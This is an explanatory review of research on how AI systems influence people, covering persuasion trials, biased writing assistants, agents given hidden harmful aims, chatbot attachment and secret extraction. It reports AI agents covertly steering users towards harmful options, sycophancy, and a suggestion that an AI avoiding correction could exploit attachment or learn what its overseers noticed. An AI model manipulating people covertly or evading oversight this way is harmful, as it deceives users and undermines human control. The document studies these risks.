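The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed that even honest evidence can steer someone who reasons perfectly. In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses which test to run but has to report the result truthfully, and the judge knows exactly how the test works.

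With no test, the judge acquits everybody, because 30% is below the threshold. With a perfect test, the judge convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor can do better with a worse test. Out of 100 defendants, let it come out positive for all 30 who are guilty and also for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An innocent defendant then has a 3 in 7 chance of a positive result. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of guilt after a positive result:

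P(guilty | positive) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 50%

That is just enough, so the judge convicts all 60 defendants who test positive. The prosecutor can't get more than 60 convictions, because at least half of those convicted must be guilty and only 30 defendants are. In general, when the prior probability of guilt is below the threshold, the highest possible conviction rate is the prior divided by the threshold, here 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

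The judge gains nothing from the test, because it replaces 30 acquittals of guilty people with 30 convictions of innocent ones. The prosecutor, without lying, gets twice as many convictions as a perfect test would produce.

Economists call this "Bayesian persuasion", and it applies to Vera too. Suppose the operation helps 30% of patients like her, and she would accept it if she thought it had at least a 50% chance of helping. An AI that chooses which scan she has could get 60% of such patients to agree. By the four questions in the table, this is rational persuasion, because the results are true, the method is open, and the patient can weigh the results. Real patients are worse off than the judge because they rarely know how their test was chosen. If Vera takes a positive scan to mean that the operation will almost certainly help her, she will overestimate its benefit.

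An adviser can give only sound reasons for a true conclusion and still wrong the listener by deliberately leaving out something the listener would want to know. We therefore need to ask how someone chose their statements, as well as whether each one is honest.

Wording raises a similar problem. Noggle cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of people survive it than when told that 10% die. An AI has to put one of the two numbers first, so some people argue that choosing the more persuasive order can't be manipulative. Noggle replies that unavoidable influence can still be manipulative, just as unavoidable bumping on a crowded train doesn't entitle a passenger to shove a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

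### Influence without argument or awareness

An AI system can change a person's answer without making an argument. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of 12 faces were more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer, without any reasons, and could change their own. They switched in about 33% of trials where the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% of trials where it agreed. Although this AI was biased, such influence isn't necessarily manipulation, because it can be sensible to defer to a program that is supposed to be good at a task.

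Writing assistants can affect people without their noticing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected what people wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Most participants didn't notice the bias, according to Technology Networks. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told the site that writing with the assistant "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

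Sterling Williams-Ceci and Naaman led a larger follow-up, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. An earlier version, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, describes two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants' opinions again moved towards the AI's position, and most were unaware of it. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even in people who didn't accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also moved people more than ready-made arguments did. This suggests that the content of the arguments doesn't fully explain the shift. The researchers also tried warning people about the bias, both before and after they wrote, but "nothing helped",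 Naaman told Scientific American.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. The writers in that study accepted only ideas they agreed with, so in a sense they stayed in charge. But the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. This resembles the prosecutor's choice of test, except that the writers didn't know about the selection. The study wasn't designed to establish cause, so the explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment.

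AI can also influence people who never use it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write paragraphs about politics with and without AI help, and 11,091 others read them without knowing which were which. The help made writers seem more opinionated and more competent. Writers objected to many of these distortions, but preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them. In another test, with 8,798 readers, AI-assisted text was more persuasive when the AI's distortions were larger, even though nobody had instructed the AI to persuade those readers.

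*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with a hidden aim, whereas the writing assistants had only a slant. The researchers randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral agent that tried to serve the user, an agent with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option, or an agent with such an aim and a set of established psychological tactics. Participants faced invented dilemmas about purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated the options before and after the conversation.

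In the emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the hidden-aim agent and 41.5% with the agent that also had tactics, compared with 12.8% for the neutral one. For purchases, the paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 59.6% against 35.8%, but its results section gives 61.4% and 59.6% against 28.3%. The purchase gap between the hidden-aim agent without tactics and the neutral one is therefore between 26 and 33 percentage points. The extra tactics made little difference to how often people switched, so someone who wanted to misuse such a system might not need to know any psychology.

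People mostly liked the agents that were working against them. In the emotional dilemmas, 86.4% found the agent with a hidden aim helpful, almost the same share as for the neutral agent. Some people became suspicious, especially about purchases, where 28.9% of those who talked to the agent with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted.

The trial by Sabour and colleagues can't show that hiding the aim caused the damage, because the manipulative agents, unlike the neutral one, both pushed harmful options and hid that they were doing so. Separating the two effects would have required an agent that openly pushed the same options. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, and nobody lost any money.

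Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, come closer to isolating the effect of secrecy. They had 488 people ask for advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim. Some people saw an interface that flagged manipulative messages, explained the tactics and revealed the agent's aim. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards that aim than the beliefs of people without the interface. This supports the idea that hidden influence depends heavily on staying hidden, though people may simply have stopped trusting an agent that had been labelled manipulative. The result also contrasts with the failed warnings about writing assistants. Flagging specific messages may help more than a general warning, but the two set-ups differ in too many other ways to be sure.

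### Is the broad definition worth keeping?

The biased writing assistants manipulated people if manipulation means hidden influence, but not if it means pressure. If it means trickery, the answer is unclear, because someone who comes to favour standardised testing hasn't necessarily made a mistake. With a broad definition of influence, researchers can measure the shift in opinion without deciding whether it was manipulation.

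A broad definition also includes harms that nobody intended, such as dependence on AI (an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*), and cases in which honest persuasion has a bad result. An employee might give an attacker access to a computer system for reasons that were sound, misleading or frightening. In each case the attacker gets access, which matters more for the system's security than which theory of manipulation the case fits.

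The narrow definitions pick out what is objectionable, which the broad one can't do. Some researchers have tried to make a broad definition do this too, by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that chooses the order of maths exercises. It would be useless if it didn't change what students believe, and a student can knowingly ask for that change.

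The narrow definitions also leave some moral questions open. Their defenders often say that manipulation is wrong because it takes away a person's autonomy, but *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. If so, whether a particular technology reduces autonomy would need to be tested. Manipulation can also be justified overall. Noggle imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into sticking to her decision may be doing the right thing, although helping her honestly would have been better.

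Influence is morally neutral, so after finding that an AI system influenced people, researchers still have to test whether it harmed them. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts an AI that gives someone facts for a healthcare decision that improves their wellbeing with one that uses fear to push them into a decision that harms their health. These cases are easy to judge because the method and the result are both good in the first and both bad in the second. But an AI could also frighten a patient into an operation that she badly needs, or give her excellent reasons for one that goes wrong because of an allergy that nobody knew about. The test therefore has to assess separately whether the method respected her judgement and whether she ended up worse off than under a stated baseline.

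Someone still has to decide what counts as worse off. For systems that recommend content, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what influence they want and afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Vera could answer both questions, but her second answer would be weaker evidence because the AI might also have changed what she approves of.

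## How far can AI change what people believe and do?

Much of the evidence on how strongly AI can influence people comes from three papers that AISI staff wrote with university researchers in 2025 and 2026, all with Kobi Hackenburg as first author. In one, the researchers measured political opinions. In another, they compared AI systems with expert human persuaders, and in the third, they tested whether people would sign real petitions. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Most had a typed conversation with a model instructed to persuade them.

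### Opinions after a nine-minute conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with about 77,000 adults in the UK. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about one issue, talked to a model that argued for one side, and then rated the statements again. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

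In the average condition, the conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards the AI's side, enough to take someone from undecided, at 50, to a mild leaning. Participants who had initially disagreed with the AI's position moved 15.2 points on average, though they also had further to go. The researchers picked out the 500 conversations that used the combinations of model, instructions and training they expected to be most persuasive. In these, opinion moved 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had initially disagreed. The newest models dated from early 2025, so these figures are old by the field's standards.

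Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by a model instead of talking to one, which is the leaflet baseline from Ruth's petition. Conversation moved opinion 2.9 points more than the message did with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 3.6 points more with its GPT-4.5. Hackenburg's team express these gains as 41% and 52%, which implies that a conversation moved opinion about ten points compared with no persuasion, and that the message alone achieved about seven of those points.

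### What made some models more persuasive

The researchers varied several things at once, so they could compare how much each one added:

| Change | Extra movement in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a program that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
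| Training on examples of persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.3, which could be chance |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

People often worry that models will become more persuasive as they get larger. Larger models did persuade better when the researchers had given them all the same post-training, the further training that shapes how a model responds. Size made no reliable difference among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart, differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points that the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computation.

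Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to estimate how much a given reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest estimate. This raised the effect of a small version of Llama, a model that anyone can download, from about six points to about nine, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Limiting access to the largest models therefore wouldn't keep persuasive AI away from people with small budgets. The same method added only 0.6 points to the effect of the companies' own models, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

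The small effect of personal information is more surprising, given how much people worry about political messages aimed at individuals. In some experiments, the models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it. In others, they also received details such as age, gender and party. This information never added as much as one point. But even models without it could read what the participant wrote and reply to it, so the experiments measured only the value of knowing about someone in advance, not the full effect of tailoring an argument.

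The team also told the models to use different rhetorical strategies. Models told to present facts and evidence moved opinion 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies from research on human persuasion, deep canvassing and moral reframing, did worse than this basic instruction. Deep canvassing starts by drawing out the other person's views, and moral reframing ties the argument to that person's values.

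### More claims, less accuracy

The more persuasive conditions contained more factual claims. The researchers used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims and found 466,769. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more change in opinion. Across all conditions, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim. As a check, two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings agreed fairly well with the model's. The model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The 500 conversations that the researchers expected to be most persuasive contained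 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conditions, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is roughly six or seven inaccurate claims in each of those 500 conversations, compared with an overall average of about one.

The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. However, they found no sign in the other conditions that inaccurate claims persuaded people better than accurate ones. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that accuracy falls because a model making more and more claims eventually runs out of reliable facts and starts using weaker material.

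These conversations fall somewhere between rational persuasion and deception. The arguments are full of facts, as in rational persuasion, but nobody can check 22 claims in nine minutes. A model that has run out of good facts isn't deceiving anyone in Gausen's sense, either. Someone who measures only the change in opinion can't tell what kind of influence caused it.

### Against champion debaters and canvassers

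If AI persuades by producing a lot of information quickly, it should beat even very good human persuaders, who can't type that fast. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships, and professional canvassers, whose job is to win support or donations from strangers. The experts could prepare in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and a control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

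The AI systems were more persuasive than every group. In one experiment, the 19 canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, moved opinion on UK policies by 6.9 points relative to the neutral chat. The AI moved it by nearly 13 points, 5.9 more than the canvassers did.

Even after the debaters got a coaching tool, the AI that had beaten them still persuaded people better. The tool let them practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have said at important moments.

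The researchers then slowed the AI to match the debaters, setting its messages to average about 51 words and making it wait about 92 seconds before replying. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and the coached debaters were now as persuasive as it was. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, and both ratings fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them fell by about half as much, and they found the slower AI more human.

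Statistics from the other conditions support this. The average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, whether the persuader was a person or an AI. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers no longer found a clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

This is good evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much it can say, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of the number of facts from other effects. Slower, shorter messages also leave less room to develop an argument or answer an objection. The number of claims was not randomly assigned, either, and a persuader who makes many claims may be better in other ways. In the experiments on opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues had also told every model to persuade by providing information, because that had worked best before. A model told to win people over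 by sympathy might have a different advantage over humans, or none.

The set-up may also have made the humans less persuasive. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as they could in an ordinary chat. They were strangers to the participants, whereas much persuasion comes from friends, doctors or colleagues whom people already trust.

In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, they talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers, or to an AI about a neutral topic. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. In the paper's November revision, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. The figures in an earlier version were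 17.2 and 6.4. The AI did far better in both versions, but only the November figures support the abstract's claim that it was more than three times as effective.

The AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice, but participants rated it above the canvassers on all seven ways of encouraging donations that the researchers asked about, including helping people plan how to act and stirring their emotions. So it's much less clear that information explains the donations than that it explains the changes in opinion.

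### How long a changed opinion lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again a month after some of the conversations with GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect on their opinions remained. GPT-4o was the only model included in this follow-up.

The experiments with human experts had a longer follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations. By then, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Hackenburg and colleagues hadn't originally planned this follow-up, and it used different models and issues from the one-month follow-up, so the two shouldn't be joined into a single curve. Together they suggest that one conversation has a real effect on opinions, but that most of it fades within a year.

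In a follow-up about four and a half months after their conversations, the donors received another £1. Those who had talked to the AI about the charity no longer gave detectably more than the control group, but the charity kept the money from the first time. Similarly, a voter who changes their mind on Monday, votes on Thursday and changes back the following month has still cast the vote. Whether a short-lived change of opinion matters depends on what someone asks the person to do while it lasts.

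We also don't know what happens when people talk to the same AI repeatedly. Repetition could keep an opinion from fading or make each new argument less effective, and we can't tell which from these follow-ups.

### Signing a petition

Changing a rating on an opinion scale takes little effort. In the petition trials, Hackenburg and colleagues instead asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions from British organisations, on subjects such as nuclear war, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate page, accept updates from the organisation and submit the form. Anyone who gave up partway counted as not having signed.

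In September 2025, a persuasive conversation with an AI raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports an increase of 19.7 points in March 2026, from about 21% to about 40%. The March trial also used different persuasion strategies and replaced two of the eight petitions, so the improvement since September may not be due to better models alone.

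The AI had less effect on other actions. In September, participants who had talked to the persuasive AI gave the organisation about 5% more of a cash bonus, or 8p on average. They could also raise money for it by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, but they made only 2.3 more clicks than the control group. The difference in clicks was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition, about child poverty. These actions evidently differ greatly in difficulty, and the effect on one is a poor guide to the effect on others.

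### Changing minds and changing actions

The petition trials also measured how much people supported each petition before and after the conversation. The models and strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures.

In September, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, using five models with three types of instruction each. They estimated each version's effect on support and its effect on signing, then calculated the correlation between the two effects, which was 0.05. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two effects rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean that neither helped to predict the other. In March, when they compared eight persuasion strategies instead, the correlation was 0.18. Chance could easily produce either result even if the two effects were unrelated.

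Correlations based on only 15 and eight data points are imprecise. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55 for the September correlation and from −0.60 to 0.79 for the March one. The March trial could therefore have missed quite a strong relationship, especially since signing varied little between its strategies, which all raised it by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. These results provide no evidence of a correlation, but they don't rule one out.

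Participants' ratings of how much they learned from the conversation strengthen the evidence for this finding. Versions from which people said they learned more tended to have larger effects on support for the petition, with correlations of 0.87 in September and 0.85 in March. For signing, the correlations were −0.15 and −0.16. So even these few versions were enough to show a strong pattern for opinions, but no such pattern appeared for signatures.

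The experimental instructions gave a similar result. In September, telling a model to present facts about the issue nearly tripled its effect on support compared with other instructions, but left its effect on signing about the same. In March, presenting facts was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures. The most effective was a combined strategy that let the model choose among all the others. Helping people make a concrete plan for when and how to act came second, and asking for a series of increasingly specific commitments came third.

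The factual strategy still raised signing by 16.2 points, about four-fifths of the average effect, but its advantage in changing opinions didn't carry over into an advantage in getting signatures. Similarly, in the research on debaters and canvassers, a large supply of facts may explain why AI systems beat them at changing opinions without explaining who would be better at getting people to act.

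One possible reason is that the two effects occurred mostly in different people. Opinions moved most among participants who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose most among those who already had. Political scientists make a similar distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it deserves less confidence than the main results. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether keen supporters' opinions moved less because they had no room left on the scale, and concluded that this didn't account for the difference.

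This means that Gausen's definition needs separate tests for what people do and what they believe. Suppose Ruth already agrees as strongly as the scale allows that the old trees need protection, but would never have got round to signing. If the AI gets her to sign, it has influenced what she does, but a survey of her opinion will show no change. Her neighbour Omar starts out opposed. The AI brings him halfway to agreeing, but he doesn't sign, so a count of signatures will miss the change in his beliefs. Both are cases of human influence, and a study would need both measurements to detect them.

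The same applies to safety research. Measuring whether an AI system changes political opinions doesn't show whether it could get a person to approve a request. A system that did badly on such a test might still be good at getting people to do things they don't object to, and a system that gets many signatures may have changed hardly anyone's views.

### Paid attention and cheap actions

All these participants were paid to take part, usually about £12 an hour. They gave the AI several minutes of attention, which a campaign would normally struggle to get. The conversations in the expert trials lasted about 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such long exchanges would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly warns that turning this ability into meaningful influence in ordinary life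 may be harder.

The actions also required little sacrifice. Signing a petition took a minute or two, and the donations came out of small bonuses that participants had only just received. No one risked a job, broke a rule or gave up savings. An AI that raises petition signing by 20 points may have a much smaller effect on acts that are forbidden or require a large sacrifice. The trials didn't test such acts, so they don't rule out a similar effect either. They also didn't test whether people become attached to a chatbot, which takes longer than one conversation.

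Finally, the researchers told the models to persuade, so the trials measure efficacy (how far an attempt at influence changes people) but not propensity (how often a model makes such attempts). A model could be excellent at getting signatures but never ask for one unless someone tells it to.

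## Can AI create attachment, uncover secrets and hide that it is a machine?

People usually take longer to become attached to a chatbot than to change an opinion, so researchers who study attachment have to follow the same people over many days. Kirk and colleagues did this in their month-long trial comparing warm chatbots with cold ones. A third of the participants had already used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

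Some accounts of this research report about 2,000 participants and others about 3,500. The month-long trial had 2,028. Another 1,506 people had a single session with the AI and answered more questions about a month later, bringing the total to 3,534.

### Setting how warm a model is

Kirk and colleagues controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector. While a model works on a reply, it turns the text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which changes them. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the model's own numbers at one of the layers:

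new numbers = model's own numbers + λ × steering vector

To find the right list, Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples, each with a warm and a cold reply to the same message. They then searched for numbers that made the warm reply more likely when added and the cold reply more likely when subtracted. Raising λ makes the model's replies warmer, and lowering it makes them colder. The five versions in the trial had λ set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 left the developer's model unchanged.

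A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but users can talk a model out of following it. Partway through simulated conversations, a user asked the model to change its style, for example to "act more like a tool". Models with written instructions moved about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models moved less than a quarter of a point.

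However, the steering vector affected sycophancy as well as warmth. Models with a higher λ were readier to tell users what they wanted to hear. Their sycophancy scores rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a somewhat wider range of λ than in the trial. Some of the trial's apparent effects of relationship-seeking may therefore have come from flattery.

### Liking and wanting

Gausen summed up the trial by saying that liking decreases while wanting increases. Liking for the warm models did decrease, but only slightly. After the first conversation, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was four points, and about half of the narrowing came from people getting used to the cold models and liking them more. Participants found warm and cold models about equally helpful throughout.

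The main measure of wanting was how sad participants felt each week that the conversations were over. Their sadness rose by about two points a week on average, and slightly faster with the warm models, while their sense that the AI understood them declined. But most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the AI, and people can be sad at the end of almost anything they have done daily for a month. Participants' plans are better evidence of wanting. Those who had talked to warm models were about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had talked to cold ones. A single session had no such effect a month later.

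For most people, liking and wanting moved in the same direction:

| | Wanted the AI more | Did not want it more |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it more | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liked it less | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Gausen's summary therefore describes just under a quarter of the participants. Kirk and colleagues call this pattern a signal of dependency. They estimate that it would appear in one extra person for every 23 who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, or one extra person for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal matters.

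Attachment was strongest at λ = 0.5, and the warmest setting put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that ordinary chatbots had become more relationship-seeking over time. The typical 2025 model matched a λ of about 0.28, which is closer to 0.5 than to the neutral setting.

Ratings of sadness are easy to give, so the researchers added a test that took participants a little time. At the end, people could either say goodbye to the AI or simply leave. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye. The odds of doing so were 2.02 times as high as after a single conversation, which implies that about 28% said goodbye in the single-session study. Kirk and colleagues describe the month-long group as "twice as likely" to say goodbye, but only the odds were twice as high, while the share was a little over one and a half times as large.

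Politeness could explain the 28%, since many people say "please" and "thank you" to chatbots. It explains the difference between the two studies less well, although the researchers didn't assign people to them at random. Warm models as a group didn't get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones. The moderately warm model got the most, but the coldest also got many. Of the people who used the coldest model, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% in the other groups.

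### No lasting benefit

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. Warm models had no detectable effect on these measures compared with cold ones. For emotional health the estimated effect was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial would probably have picked up even a fairly small benefit or harm. People felt a little better straight after talking to a warm model, but this boost shrank over the weeks.

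The topic of conversation seemed to matter slightly more. People who discussed personal problems ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed government policy. But compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed personal problems fared no differently, while those who discussed policy seemed to benefit. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the personal conversations deprived people of a benefit rather than directly harming them. These results are averages for the general population, so they can't rule out serious harm to a few vulnerable users, such as those whose deaths have led to lawsuits.

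*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a similar four-week trial with 981 people. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran it, so it is independent of AISI but not of the AI industry. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round.

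Fang and colleagues did randomly assign the kind of conversation, but their results differ from Kirk's. Personal conversations tended to make people less emotionally dependent than open-ended ones in Fang's MIT trial, whereas in Kirk's trial they made people rely on the AI more than policy debates did. The trials used different comparison conversations and different questions about dependence, so both results could be right. Still, it is too early to say that confiding in a chatbot makes people dependent on it.

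### Is a changed feeling a harm in itself?

A changed feeling counts as influence under Gausen's definition, but whether it also counts as harm depends on why feelings matter.

On one view, suffering is bad for the person who suffers, even if it has no further consequences. Suppose Nadia's companion app closes down and she is miserable for a week. She goes to work as usual, votes as she always has and tells nobody. She has still had a worse week than she would have had if she had never used the app. Someone who measured only her beliefs and actions would miss this.

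But the evenings Nadia enjoyed also count, so the comparison should cover the whole time she had the app, not just the week after it closed. And missing someone isn't usually a sign that they harmed us. People make friends knowing that they may one day grieve for them. Kirk and colleagues similarly note that in human relationships, excitement normally fades while attachment deepens. They are worried because attachment to the AI grew without any sign of the benefits that usually make it worthwhile.

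On the other view, a feeling matters because of what the person goes on to believe or do. AISI's 2025 agenda leaned towards this view in its treatment of emotional bonds. The trial offers it some support, because the warm models changed beliefs as well as feelings. Participants who talked to them rated the AI 14 points closer to a friend on a scale from tool to friend, and were 11 points more inclined to say that AI seems conscious. Their belief that AI systems really are conscious and have feelings rose by five points, though most still thought it untrue. This belief did not change detectably after a single session.

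The trial shows that attachment to an AI can grow, but not that attached people would make worse decisions about safety. Nobody in the trial asked participants to do anything for the AI's sake, and the only behaviour that tested their attachment was a goodbye that took a little time. Such attachment could still contribute to a larger threat. An engineer who has worked alongside an assistant for a year might put off replacing it, or give it the benefit of the doubt when its records look odd. Someone who thinks the assistant can suffer might object to switching it off.

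The second view is also incomplete. A user who grew fond of a model because of experiences it had made up might resent the deception, even if the fondness was pleasant and had no further effects. Neither the user's mood nor their later actions would fully capture that complaint.

Different views can suit different purposes. A regulator of companion apps has good reason to treat users' feelings as an outcome in their own right. For someone analysing loss of control, only the second view matters. If the engineer is sad about switching the system off but does it anyway, the attachment has not helped the system.

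### Getting people to reveal what they know

Attachment might also make people more willing to share secrets, but participants in the trial seemed to need little encouragement. They rated their comfort with sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average, well above their scores on the other measures of attachment. A warm model raised this rating by only 2.5 points compared with a cold one. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) reports a trial in which chatbots designed to extract personal information got more of it than ordinary ones did, and social strategies worked best.

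AISI studied a harder case, in which people have a reason to hide information. In the game from its agenda, a detective trying to work out a target's gender needs to ask questions that draw out clues and judge whether the answers are honest. A detective could be good at one of these and poor at the other.

In her 2025 talk, Gausen said that AI systems were "superhuman in the ability to extract secret information from users". She based this on her team's games of deception, in which human players had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI. A system could therefore succeed by asking clever questions, or by passing for a person so that players saw no reason to be careful. Gausen gave no scores, so it is unclear how far the systems outperformed people.

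AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a summary of two years' research, returned to the subject a year later. It reports that, when reading recorded conversations, people were correct 53% of the time, the best frontier models (the most capable ones available) about 57%, and open models with fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) up to 74%.

These scores neither confirm nor refute the 2025 claim, because they are for a different task. Someone who reads a transcript can't ask a follow-up question, win the target's trust or pass for human. If readers had to choose between two equally likely answers, as in the gender game, they would get 50% right by guessing. People would then be barely better than guessing, and a frontier model's four-point lead would hardly count as superhuman. But the 2025 claim could still be correct, because a system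 might be excellent at drawing people out and mediocre at spotting lies in a conversation between others.

The low human score is not surprising. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) notes that people generally detect deception only slightly better than chance, partly because they look for the wrong signs and partly because the real signs are weak. The paper also shows that deceiving involves more than one ability. People and a language model rewrote statements to fool a program that had learned to tell true ones from false ones. The language model was better at making false statements look true, but only the people managed to make true statements look false.

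Of the three scores, the 74% matters most for security. It suggests that the transcripts contain clues that people and general-purpose models overlook. Open models with extra training seem to outperform the best commercial ones, so testing only commercial models would underestimate what a determined person could build. But the training may also have taught the models how paid volunteers tend to lie in this game, which would help much less with an employee's emails. Testing the models on conversations from a quite different setting would show whether their skill carries over.

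Information is mostly useful to an attacker as preparation for deceiving someone later. It helps to know who can approve a request, or which of a company's rules people actually follow. An AI system trying to avoid correction might also benefit from knowing what its overseers had noticed. Players in the games had little to lose by revealing their secrets, so the results don't show how well an attacker or an AI system could get such information from trained staff.

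### Admitting to being a machine

People can be careful around a machine only if they know they're talking to one. AISI points out that those who don't know may share sensitive information more freely. In one experiment, people recognised AI-generated speech only 60% of the time, so listening closely is not much help, and the remaining option is to ask whether the speaker is an AI.

In *RealityTest* (2026), AISI researchers studied what people ask and how models answer. They gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations, for example with a customer service agent or a match on a dating site, and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was human. Only 31% of replies asked this directly. Others asked questions such as "Are you married?" or suggested a video call, and many made no attempt to find out. Direct questions were less common in dating conversations,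 probably because they might offend a real person.

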